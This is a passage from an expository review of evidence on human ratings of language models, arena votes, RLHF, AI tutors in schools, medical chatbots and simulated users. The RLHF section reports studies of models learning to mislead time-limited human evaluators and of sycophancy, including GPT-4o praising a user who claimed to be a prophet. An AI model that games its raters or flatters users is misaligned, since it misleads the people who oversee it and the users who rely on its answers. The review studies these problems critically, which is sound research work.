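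Such a test should also include the explanation-only design with some false explanations, because nobody who tried that design ever saw one.

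## Ratings and preference votes by people who may not check

Evaluations of language models often have people rate an answer or choose the better of two, and seldom test what people learn or which planted errors they catch. Someone can give a rating or preference without checking any facts, and their response counts as much as anyone else's.

### How people rate answers and where the ratings go

In a side-by-side comparison, a rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. In rubric scoring, the rater works through a list of criteria, such as whether a legal memo gives the right deadline, and awards or deducts points for each. Public voting sites, often called arenas, use side-by-side comparison. Visitors to LMArena, for example, type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote.

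Arenas commonly turn votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each language model a strength *β* such that

chance that A beats B = e^*β*(A) ÷ (e^*β*(A) + e^*β*(B))

and finds the strengths that best fit all the votes. If A beats B in 75% of votes, the odds are three to one, and A's strength is higher by ln 3, or about 1.1.

Developers also use votes to train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they collect votes comparing answers and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. They then adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its answers highly. If raters tend to favour long answers, the language model will probably learn to write them.

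*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) explains why developers find it hard to tell whether a rater is making an effort. Two people can legitimately prefer different answers, so there is usually no correct vote to compare a rater's vote with. Training results don't help much either, because they arrive late and combine many people's votes.

### A vote without a check

Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone asks when a museum is free to enter. One model correctly answers "the first Sunday of the month". The other gives a bold heading, a neat list of opening hours and a confident statement that entry is free every Sunday. Raters who look at the museum's website choose the correct answer 95% of the time. Raters who don't look can judge only by appearance, and they choose it 30% of the time. If 20% of raters look, the correct answer's share of the vote is

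0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.43

and the wrong answer wins. Collecting more votes won't help, because raters who don't check tend to make the same mistake, so their errors don't cancel out. The correct answer draws level only when about 31% of raters check.

Raters can reasonably prefer a longer answer, because detail is often useful and headings make a long answer easier to read. But neither detail nor headings show whether a claim in the answer, such as that entry is free on Sunday, is true.

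### Two minutes or five

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, found a case where the quicker of two rating methods produced better ratings. They had the language model Claude Opus 4.6 carry out 30 legal tasks, such as drafting questions for a first client interview, with instructions to produce excellent, good or intermediate work. Then 51 lawyers judged the results, alternating from task to task between side-by-side comparison and an expert-written rubric.

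| | Side by side | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Median time per judgment (minutes) | 1.92 | 4.73 |
| Judgments that favoured the output meant to be better | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Correlation with the intended order (1 is perfect) | 0.908 | 0.150 |

(Tied rubric scores count as half in the second row. The correlation pools all the lawyers' judgments on a task, which is why it can be high when individual judgments are often wrong.)

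The output meant to be better was also the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons. Someone could therefore have easily beaten the lawyers by always picking the longer output, so a high score on this test doesn't prove careful reading. The lawyers weren't just picking the longer output, or they would have scored 99% too, but they probably didn't read everything. By a rough calculation from the published word counts, the three outputs for a task came to about 4,000 words, and three comparisons at the median pace took about six minutes. Reading everything in that time would require a speed of nearly 700 words a minute, around three times the usual rate.

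To find out how much length mattered, the researchers had 12 of the lawyers repeat 300 comparisons. The excellent output stayed the same, but the model wrote a new version of the weaker one, with a target length as far above the excellent output's as the original had been below it. The lawyers' preference for the excellent output fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

Yang and colleagues then divided the excellent output's original advantage over chance into a part associated with length, *L*, and a part for everything else, *Q*. They assumed that being longer helps the excellent output exactly as much as being shorter hurts it, and that nothing else about the comparison changes. In percentage points,

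- before: 50 + *Q* + *L* = 70.3
- after: 50 + *Q* − *L* = 43.7

so *L* is 13.3 and *Q* is 7.0. The original advantage was 20.3 points, and 13.3 is about 66% of that. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval running from roughly 44% to 94%.

The assumption may not hold. *L* is too high if the longer version also contained better analysis, because some of the fall was then due to quality, and too low if the model padded the longer version. *L* also isn't necessarily all bias, because covering unusual cases and competing interpretations takes space.

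Even so, the study suggests that more effort doesn't always give a better rating. The lawyers spent about two and a half times as long on each rubric score, yet the scores barely recovered the intended order. When the researchers compared outputs of different quality on individual criteria, about three quarters of the comparisons were ties, so much of the lawyers' effort went into questions that didn't separate the outputs. With a better rubric, the lawyers might have used the same time well.

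The study is weaker evidence that quick judgments are good ones. Under the same assumption, the lawyers would have chosen the excellent output only about 57% of the time if the lengths had been equal. That isn't far above the rubric's 54%, although the two figures cover different comparisons and length may have affected the rubric scores too. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that side-by-side comparison may have been faster partly because the lawyers used shortcuts such as favouring the longer output.

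### What public votes reward

Researchers can estimate what voters reward by adding features such as length to the Bradley-Terry model. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) did this with about 12,000 public votes on chatbots that search the web. In *SciArena*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did the same with over 20,000 votes on answers to scientific questions. Their initial voters were 102 researchers, who had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers and received an hour's training.

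| Feature of the answer | Public voters | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Greater length | 0.334 | 0.141 |
| More citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Citations that support the claim | 0.285 | 0.155 |
| Citations that don't support the claim | 0.273 | −0.154 |

A positive number means answers with more of the feature tended to win. The numbers are log-odds per standardised unit of difference, so 0.334 for length means an answer one unit longer would beat an otherwise equal one about 58% of the time.

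Public voters gave irrelevant citations almost as much credit as supporting ones. This would fit with most voters never opening the sources, like most participants in the experiments on links and citations. But the analysis is correlational, and answers with many citations may have been better in other ways. It also covered only about 800 conversations and relied on a language model to judge whether each citation supported its claim.

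Researchers penalised unsupported citations, perhaps because they knew the literature well enough to spot a misplaced reference without opening it. Expertise may not explain the whole difference, because Zhao and colleagues removed most formatting and gave both models the same retrieved passages. They also counted citations that contradicted the claim together with irrelevant ones, whereas the 0.273 covers only irrelevant citations.

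Formatting seems to matter as well. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyses about 137,000 votes from an arena backed by the French government. Of the features it measured, bold text and varied vocabulary were most consistently associated with winning. The arena's paper, *compar:IA* (2026), acknowledges that some users may not read both answers carefully and may judge by length, tone or formatting, but adds that this reflects how people use such systems. That defence is fair if the ranking is meant to show which answers people like at a glance, but not if readers take it as a measure of accuracy.

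### Slower raters and expert raters

Voting data can't show how the same people would have voted with more time. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, a 2026 experiment, comes closer by varying how much time people had and when they could use a language model, although its participants evaluated sources and did not compare AI answers. People with enough time were better at judging whether sources were relevant and trustworthy and which side they supported. But among them, those who could use the model throughout scored 34.0% for judging trustworthiness, compared with 44.3% for those without it. The paper advises caution about this modest difference.

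Fast raters don't always give bad ratings. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people each compared 60 pairs of short stories, and their median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds per pair. The fastest rater typically got through two 450-word stories and six ratings in under two minutes, but leaving that person out changed the results about as much as leaving out some of the slower raters.

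Expertise seems to help with some kinds of rating. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) describes conversations in which crowdworkers and experts interpreted the same reply very differently, and suggests that the crowdworkers lacked nuance or paid too little attention to the context. In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), researchers reviewed 108 crowdworker annotations and judged only 45.3% of them correct, although the workers had passed a qualification task. Neither result shows whether the crowdworkers lacked the skill or made too little effort.

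### The annotator who always chose Response 1

A small study can depend heavily on one careless rater. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) examined whether language models used as judges like markdown (headings, bullet points and bold text) more than people do. Three people each compared 30 pairs of answers with the same content, one formatted with markdown and one in plain prose. One rater chose "Response 1" every time, with the same confidence rating.

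Because the order was random, this produced 14 votes for markdown and 16 for prose, which looks just like random clicking. Soumik excluded this person, which left two people, including Soumik, as the human baseline. They chose markdown 63% and 50% of the time, an average of 57%, while four of the five language models chose it between 73% and 97% of the time.

Keeping the third person's votes would have lowered the human average only to 53%. But if markdown had always come first, that person's clicks would have counted as 30 votes for it and raised the average to 71%, nearly matching one of the models. Random order prevented this large error, but it couldn't make up for having only two usable raters. Those two agreed on 53% of pairs, which could mean that the choice was a toss-up, as Soumik concludes, or that they weren't reading closely either.

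### Raters who ask an AI

Paid raters may also hand the work to a language model, and some companies and researchers try to guard against this. According to *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), both firms that supplied annotators for its large preference dataset took steps to stop them from using language models. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) disabled copying and pasting for its crowdworkers. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveys researchers about what made them suspect that workers had used a language model and what they did with those responses.

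Precautions and suspicions don't show how common the practice is. It is probably even harder to detect in votes than in written responses, because a vote has no text to examine. Someone can also get around a ban on pasting by photographing the screen.

If raters pass on a model's choices, they also pass on its biases. In Soumik's comparison, replacing a person with one of the four models that strongly preferred markdown would have made people seem to like markdown more. A developer who trained on such votes would be training on another AI's preferences while believing they were human.

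### Training on approval

If raters approve wrong answers that look right, RLHF could teach a model to produce more of them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using programming problems and questions about long passages. People had ten minutes to judge a program and three minutes to judge an answer about a passage. They could consult the passage, but at about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), it was too long to read in that time.

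After RLHF, people approved the model's output more often, but the output was hardly more likely to be correct. In one version of the passage task, people accepted 41% of wrong answers before RLHF and 65% afterwards. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18 percentage points.

Only the people who evaluated the model had a time limit. For the passage task, the researchers trained one reward model on human judgments made without a time limit and another on public arena votes. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, because their evaluators tended to rely on a few simple tests.

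In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious faults in the experiment's code. It cut the passages so short that about 87% of examples didn't contain enough information to answer the question, and the reward models never saw the passages. Neither the language model nor the reward model could usually tell which answer was right, so training mostly rewarded arguments that sounded good.

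Chandna and colleagues reran one version of the passage task with the full text and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, instead of staying flat. When they cut the text again and kept their other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The original result therefore seems to have depended on details of the set-up. But the rerun covered only one of the three original versions and didn't repeat the tests with people.

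The 2024 figures are therefore a poor guide to ordinary RLHF, but the risk they were meant to measure is still plausible. Chandna and colleagues say that training on feedback from users, rather than paid annotators, has led to misleading behaviour in released products. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) links current RLHF methods to sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Its example is GPT-4o, which, after an April 2025 update, praised a user who claimed to feel like a god and a prophet. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes conditions under which preference data can make models more sycophantic.

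Bad votes can also go unnoticed in training. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained two sizes of reward model on preference data after randomly swapping the winner and loser in some pairs. Swapping 16% of the labels halved the smaller model's average margin between better and worse answers, and swapping 33% halved the larger model's. But swapping 10% lowered accuracy, the figure developers usually watch, by only 0.9 percentage points.

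Swapping half the labels in preference data removes all information about what people preferred. A reward model trained on such data still scored longer answers higher, with a correlation of 0.39 between score and length, compared with 0.16 for a model trained on clean data. Careless votes may therefore make a reward model score longer answers higher even if the raters don't prefer them. Raters who do prefer long answers would presumably strengthen this effect.

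### Correcting for style

Arenas can adjust their rankings for length and formatting after voting ends. The method adds these features to the Bradley-Terry model, so that a language model gets less credit for wins that its style would predict. This needs no new votes, but it doesn't show whether voters liked a long answer for its length or for its additional content. *What Wins a Vote?* notes that the order of the models changed when researchers adjusted LMArena's ranking this way, but they couldn't determine whether style was a bias or a sign of quality.

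In the legal study, the better output was longer 99.3% of the time, so no statistical adjustment could reliably separate the effect of length from that of quality. The researchers had to create long, weaker outputs to estimate the effect of length.

Using expert raters reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The lawyers had a median of ten years' experience and still responded strongly to length. In a pilot study reported in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, Miletić and Falk (2026) had 20 experts rate passages from research papers alongside versions polished by a language model. The experts found the polished versions easier to understand and more exciting, although the model had only been asked to improve the writing. They may well have been right about the prose, but their ratings are weak evidence of whether the science is sound.

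### Making raters read and explain

Minimum reading times are easy to impose but often allow a lot of skimming. In *Communication Styles and Reader Preferences of LLM- and Human-authored COVID-19 Information Explanations*, Zhou, Venkatachalam and colleagues (2025) accepted data only from participants who spent more than five minutes reading. Each of the 99 participants compared five pairs of fact-checking articles, about 3,400 words in all, so someone reading at nearly 700 words a minute could pass. About 62% preferred the AI-written articles to those by professional fact-checkers, citing their structure and neutral tone among other reasons. The study had no group without a minimum reading time, so it can't show whether the rule changed anyone's vote.

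Requiring a reason for each vote might make raters think harder. In *SocialArena* (2026), annotators had to justify every preference, and the longer answer won only 51% of the time. The paper attributes this near-even split partly to the justifications, but the answers were also short, winners and losers differed by a median of three tokens, and the annotators followed detailed criteria. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show which of these mattered.

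The reason people write for a vote may also have little to do with why they cast it. Wu had 50 people choose between pairs of AI answers and explain their choices. In a fifth of the trials, the page where they wrote the explanation secretly showed the answer they had rejected. Participants did not object in 91% of these trials, and their explanations were as long as those for answers they had actually chosen and took about as long to write. One participant had chosen an answer linking Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. When shown the rejected answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

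This doesn't mean that 91% of votes are meaningless, since the original choices were already on record and people may have read both answers properly before forgetting which one they picked. Some explanations also matched the original choice. But a fluent justification is evidently weak evidence that the rater had good reasons when voting. Reasons might be harder to fake if, before voting, raters had to quote the sentence that decided their vote.

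Asking the same question twice can reveal votes that were close to guesses. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and chose the same side 68% of the time. They did so for 74% of strong preferences and 59% of slight ones, so the researchers used only the strong ones to test their models. Researchers voting on scientific answers were more consistent, agreeing with themselves 94% of the time after at least two weeks. Consistent votes don't prove that people checked the answers, since someone who always picks the longer answer will also agree with themselves every time.

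### AI help for raters

Raters could check more if an AI did some of the work, for example by finding evidence for each claim. This could be especially useful for answers too long or technical for a person to check alone. But people who overrely on an AI's answers may overrely on its checks too. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that raters given the answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI, which could remove the benefit of having a person involved.

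*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compares several ways of helping raters check facts. Raters tended to overrely on the AI when they saw its verdict with either its confidence or its evidence and reasoning. Those who saw two opposing arguments or only search results did not seem to overrely on it. However, they did no better than raters without help when the AI was right, and no worse when it was wrong. The researchers suggest that these raters may have ignored the help.

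AI assistance that raters ignore will look safe if researchers measure only overreliance. To test whether the assistance improves checking, researchers could include pairs of a short correct answer and a long wrong one, and randomly assign some raters to work without the AI. They could then compare the two groups separately on pairs where the AI's advice is right and pairs where it is wrong.

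## Trials, records and surveys of everyday use

Most of the experiments so far showed people an AI's output and paid them to work with it. Outside a study, people can close the window, paste the answer without reading it or never open the tool. Field trials, activity logs and surveys capture something closer to ordinary use, but they measure different things and their results don't always agree.

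### The effect of offering a tool

In a typical field trial, researchers offer a tool to some people at random and compare everyone who got the offer with everyone who didn't. They keep the people who ignored the offer, because dropping them would mean comparing keen users with a mixture of keen and reluctant people. The result is the average effect of the offer, which is roughly

effect of the offer = share who use the tool × average effect on those users

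In a hypothetical example, a school district tests two reading apps. The first raises its users' scores by 0.50 standard deviations, enough to put an average pupil ahead of about 69% of their classmates, but only 10% of pupils use it. The second raises scores by 0.05 standard deviations, and every pupil uses it. Averaged over all pupils, the effect is 0.05 in both trials, so the district can't tell from that figure alone which app needs more users and which needs improving.

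A researcher who knows the share of users can divide the average effect of the offer by it to recover the 0.50, but only if the offer does nothing for people who don't use the tool. A teacher who gets the excellent app might replan lessons for the whole class, and dividing by 10% would then credit the users with gains that other pupils made. The 0.50 is also the effect on pupils who chose to use the app. If they are the ones who enjoy thinking hard, persuading everyone else to open it may produce much smaller gains.

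### A tutor that students seldom asked

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed 18 Tennessee middle schools for two school years. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two grades whose remedial mathematics groups practised on Khan Academy, an online learning site, with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, which asks guiding questions instead of giving answers. The other grades had their usual remedial lessons, which in 14 of the schools included other practice software.

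The offer raised scores by about 0.06 standard deviations over a school year, and by 0.084 in the second year, when students practised more. Oreopoulos and Low divided the second-year effect by a participation rate of 61% to get 0.14. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, called 0.14 "the number I want to anchor on".

Participation here means remaining in the remedial sessions, which students left once their scores were high enough, not talking to the tutor. The 0.14 is therefore an estimate for a full year in the whole programme, and Oreopoulos and Low note that it is too high if students who left kept some of the benefit.

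Logs from 563 students in the second year show how they used the tutor. Nearly all of them (96%) sent it at least one message, but the median student did so on only a third of practice days, and in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most of the messages contained little mathematics:

| Kind of message | Share |
|---|---|
| Short answer to one of the tutor's questions | 39.4% |
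| Click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% |
| Mathematical question or step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| Low effort, such as "idk" or asking for the answer | 12.6% |
| Off task, such as asking for a joke | 9.3% |

The short answers are hard to interpret. A student who types "48" may be guessing, or may have worked it out and given all that the tutor's question required.

The gains probably came mostly from practice. Each hour on the site brought a gain of about 0.007 standard deviations, within the range of 0.005 to 0.009 that an earlier study found for Khan Academy without the AI. Among students who had the tutor, those who mastered more skills improved more, while the number of chats made no difference after accounting for skills mastered. Students chose how much to chat, so this last result is only a correlation. Too few students used the tutor properly for the trial to show much about its effect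 on those who do. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat, an education news site, that the tool is ready for a keen student, but "most students don't use it that way".

In January 2026 Khan Academy made its tutor easier to reach by opening the chat automatically shortly after the page loaded. The logs show no detectable change in how often students wrote to it.

### Teacher-led lessons in Sierra Leone

Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial in Sierra Leone with a much larger effect. For eight weeks, 24 of 48 mathematics classes used Guided Learning, a study mode of Google's Gemini chatbot, in about half their lessons. The teacher introduced the topic, pairs of students worked through it with Gemini, and the class then discussed it. Scores in the Gemini classes rose by 0.258 standard deviations compared with classes that had ordinary lessons.

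| | Tennessee, second year | Sierra Leone |
|---|---|---|
| Students | Below grade level, in remedial groups | Whole classes |
| Comparison group | Remedial lessons, often with other software | Ordinary lessons |
| Average time with the tool | 11 hours in a year | 15 hours in eight weeks |
| Who got the chat started | The student | The teacher, as part of the lesson |
| Effect of the offer | 0.084 | 0.258 |
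| 95% interval | 0.00 to 0.16 | 0.03 to 0.49 |

According to the report, 69% of students reached the 12 hours that the researchers had requested. Those hours come from attendance records, which would also count a student who sat beside a tablet while a partner typed. The figure therefore doesn't establish that the students in Sierra Leone engaged with the AI and those in Tennessee didn't.

Judging by message counts, it also seems unlikely that the larger gain in Sierra Leone came simply from more typing. Students there exchanged 113,344 messages with Gemini. If students sent half of them, each pair sent about nine an hour. Tennessee students who were still in the programme sent around 14 an hour, based on 2.7 chats a week, about four student messages per chat and 45 minutes of weekly practice. Both rates are rough. The Tennessee figure includes clicks on suggested prompts, and a minority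 of heavy users raise it, since about half of students opened no chat in a typical week. The Sierra Leone hours presumably include class discussion away from the screen.

The content of the conversations did differ. In Sierra Leone, 97% of messages were on topic, and students mainly wanted a direct answer in only 5% of conversations. This was partly because teachers prepared opening prompts and questions for students to use.

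Neither trial isolates the effect of the AI. In Sierra Leone, no class had the same structured pair work with a textbook in place of Gemini, and Google and Fab AI describe the intervention as a combination of lesson structure, teaching, work with peers and AI. The trials also used different tests in different countries with different kinds of student, and a company was evaluating its own product in only one of them. Stronger students gained more in Sierra Leone, where qualified teachers are scarce. The Sierra Leone interval is wide enough to include a true effect no larger than the one in Tennessee.

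The report also estimates that completing 12 hours raised scores by 0.380 standard deviations. This is close to 0.258 divided by 69%, a calculation that assumes a student who did 11 hours gained nothing. The report's estimate of 0.016 per hour would give only 0.19 for 12 hours. The estimated effect on users in the same trial can therefore double depending on who counts as a user.

### Getting students to use a tutor

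*Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) tested whether low use is the only problem to fix, using an AI reading tutor in two school districts. Pupils were supposed to have at least two 30-minute sessions a week. Of those who worked alone, 61% in one district and 53% in the other ever used the tutor, and average use was 2.2 and 5.2 minutes a week, respectively.

Other pupils had a human helper, who encouraged them but didn't teach reading. In the first district, these pupils used the tutor for about one minute a week longer and read 71% more stories. In the second, they used it for about four minutes a week longer and read 80% more stories, or about two a week instead of one. Reading scores didn't improve in either district, which isn't surprising, because the company that provides the tutor says benefits typically begin at 30 minutes a week.

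Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, came closer to isolating the AI's effect by giving more than 6,000 middle-school students the same mathematics software with or without an AI tutor. Some students also had to get three questions right in a row before moving on, which gave them a reason to understand their mistakes.

The tutor slowed students down, but after a mistake they were more likely to get the next attempt right. A week later, among students with the three-in-a-row rule, those with the tutor scored about three percentage points higher on a question type they had practised in the first exercise, though the gain was only marginally significant. They scored no higher on the matching type they hadn't practised. The rule alone led to more practice but did not clearly improve scores on the later test.

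Like cognitive forcing, the rule makes it harder to continue without thinking. The results suggest that such a rule works best when students can get useful help at the moment they get stuck, though a stronger test would need more than one question per topic.

### Less time on problems a chatbot can solve

School tutors like these withhold answers, but students can get them from an ordinary chatbot. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this on ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. They couldn't see who was using a chatbot, so they compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot in seconds, with graph problems, which require students to read a plot and move parts of it on the screen.

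The study covers 3.2 million records from 2015 to 2025. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, time spent on word problems relative to graph problems fell by 27% among college students, 31% among high-school students and 9% among middle-school students. It didn't detectably change in Grade 5, where children have less freedom to use a chatbot. Before ChatGPT, high-school and college students had been spending slightly more time on word problems relative to graph problems, so the fall does not continue an older trend.

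Students might have become quicker at word problems for some other reason, but a general improvement in speed should appear whether or not they are supervised. The researchers therefore examined a placement test that universities use to assign students to mathematics courses, which some students take under supervision and others take alone. Response times on word problems fell by 12% relative to graph problems in the unsupervised tests and didn't change in the supervised ones.

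The placement test also contained randomly assigned questions that checked what students remembered. Compared with graph problems, the odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% under supervision and rose by 85% without it. For a question that 60% of students used to answer correctly, that means about 53% with supervision and 74% without. Someone who saw only the unsupervised scores would conclude that students were learning more.

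This is good evidence that many students use AI to answer questions, and weaker evidence that they learn less as a result. The supervised result comes from 6,698 answers, and the true fall in the odds could be anywhere from 2% to 44%. The study-time records and the test come from different groups of students, so nobody can trace a pasted homework problem to a failed test question. Students who take the test under supervision may also differ from those who take it at home. Four of the five researchers work for the company that owns ALEKS, which has an interest in how universities respond to AI.

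Rismanchian and colleagues cite a randomised trial with about 1,000 high-school students in which unrestricted access to GPT-4 improved practice scores by 48% but lowered scores on later exams taken without AI by 17%. According to Oreopoulos and Low, a version of the chatbot that only gave guidance avoided the harm.

Rismanchian and colleagues interpret the pattern as cognitive surrender across a whole population. But the logs don't record how closely students read the AI's answers. A student would have finished quickly whether they studied a chatbot's solution carefully or pasted it unread.

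### Medical advice from a chatbot

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do when they feel ill. In late 2024, 1,298 people in the UK read descriptions of imaginary cases, such as a student with a sudden severe headache. They named possible conditions and chose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some had to use one of three language models, and the rest used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

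| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Below 34.5% | Below 44.2% |
| Simulated users with the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |

People with a chatbot were significantly worse at naming a relevant condition than people without one, and no better at choosing what to do. Testing the models alone would have been very misleading about how much they help.

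In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, compared with about 95% when they read the full case. Participants had often left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. Participants then left many of the relevant suggestions out of their answers. The models suggested about 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were right. Of the conditions that participants listed, 39% were right, only slightly better than if they had picked from the chatbot's suggestions at random.

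It is unclear how much of this comes from low engagement. Someone can read every word of a chatbot's reply and still not know whether a headache suggests a migraine or a bleed in the brain. The models' inconsistency made this harder. When two people described nearly the same symptoms of a brain bleed, one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. At least one participant was thoroughly engaged and held back a symptom to test whether the chatbot's suggestions fitted it.

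The gap for naming conditions may also be somewhat exaggerated. One relevant condition was enough to count as a success, so longer lists had a better chance, and participants listed only 1.3 conditions on average. Participants earned £2.25 and weren't really ill, so they may have taken less care than a worried patient would. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing symptoms, which would fix the first loss of information but not necessarily the second.

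### Simulated users

Tests with people are slow and expensive, so developers often have a second language model play the user. Bean and colleagues tried this with 300 simulated conversations, and the simulated patients did much better than people did. They also poorly predicted which cases people would find difficult. In cases where simulated patients chose the right action 10 percentage points more often, people did so only two or three points more often. How well simulated patients named the conditions in a case was unrelated to how well people did.

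One likely reason is that a simulated patient processes all of its illness description and all of the chatbot's reply. Developers could instruct it to skim or forget things, but to do this realistically they would first need to know how often people skim and forget, which is what they hoped to learn from the simulation.

Simulated users also gave uniformly more positive feedback than people did in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which compared 31 simulators with 451 people on a benchmark in which an AI agent handles users' requests. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), conversations with simulated and real users were about the same length, but simulated users asked questions in 19% of their turns, compared with 10% for real users. They used polite phrases such as "please" in 39% of their turns, compared with 20% for real users.

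A result in *SWE-Together* (2026) seems to favour simulation. Four annotators saw pairs of coding sessions, one with a real user and one with a simulated user, and picked the simulated user as the real one 46% of the time, which is close to chance. But a simulator can sound like a programmer without missing the errors that a programmer would miss. An evaluation that depends on engagement needs the simulator to miss those errors, and this test didn't measure whether it does.

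### What people say about their own thinking

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, asked 319 people who used AI for office work and similar jobs to describe when and how they thought critically while using it, and collected 936 examples. According to THE Journal's *Study Finds Generative AI Could Inhibit Critical Thinking* (2025), people more confident in the AI tended to report less critical thinking, while those more confident in their own skills tended to report more. People also relied on the AI more when they were short of time or didn't know the subject, according to Communications of the ACM.

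This fits the experiments, in which people who trusted AI more were also more likely to follow its wrong advice. But the survey can't show that confidence in AI causes people to think less. People who rarely check an AI's work will find few of its mistakes, which would keep their confidence high. People who are confident in their own skills may also just be more willing to describe what they do as critical thinking.

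Communications of the ACM also describes a Beijing Normal University study of how 1,000 students interacted with ChatGPT. The students' general willingness to think hard mattered more than their wish to find out whether a particular claim was accurate. This resembles the findings on need for cognition but adds little to them, because the article gives no figures.

In a survey of 1,000 US college students reported by USC, most said they used AI to get quick solutions with little effort, though those whose professors encouraged thoughtful use were more likely to use it for learning. *Students Are Worried That AI Will Hurt Their Critical Thinking Skills* (Prothero, 2026) reports a survey by the research organisation RAND in which nearly seven in ten US middle- and high-school students were concerned that using AI for schoolwork was eroding their critical thinking. The RAND finding measures concern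 rather than lost skill, but it counts against the idea that students use AI for quick solutions because they see no risk in it.

The college survey seems to conflict with the logs from Sierra Leone, where students rarely sought direct answers. The setting probably explains the difference. The students in Sierra Leone had a teacher in the room and a chatbot designed to respond with questions, while a college student working alone can choose any chatbot and ask it for anything.

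A more serious disagreement is over how much students use AI to avoid work. Rismanchian and colleagues cite surveys in which high-school students reported about as much cheating after ChatGPT as before it, yet high-school students' time on word problems fell by almost a third. Both could be true, since students may not consider it cheating to use a chatbot for practice. But some students evidently lie about using AI. In a study of 70 undergraduates that the same paper describes, more than half of those whose work showed clear signs of AI use denied it.

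Survey respondents may honestly remember checking a draft, but they can't say how many errors they missed. Surveys are more useful for finding out why people behave a certain way. Freelancer.com's records show that workers sent most AI-written cover letters almost unchanged, but not whether those workers were in a hurry, trusted the tool or had read the letter and liked it. A short question right after someone sends a draft could help distinguish these reasons. Only a random sample of users should see it, because being asked may lead people to read the next draft more carefully.
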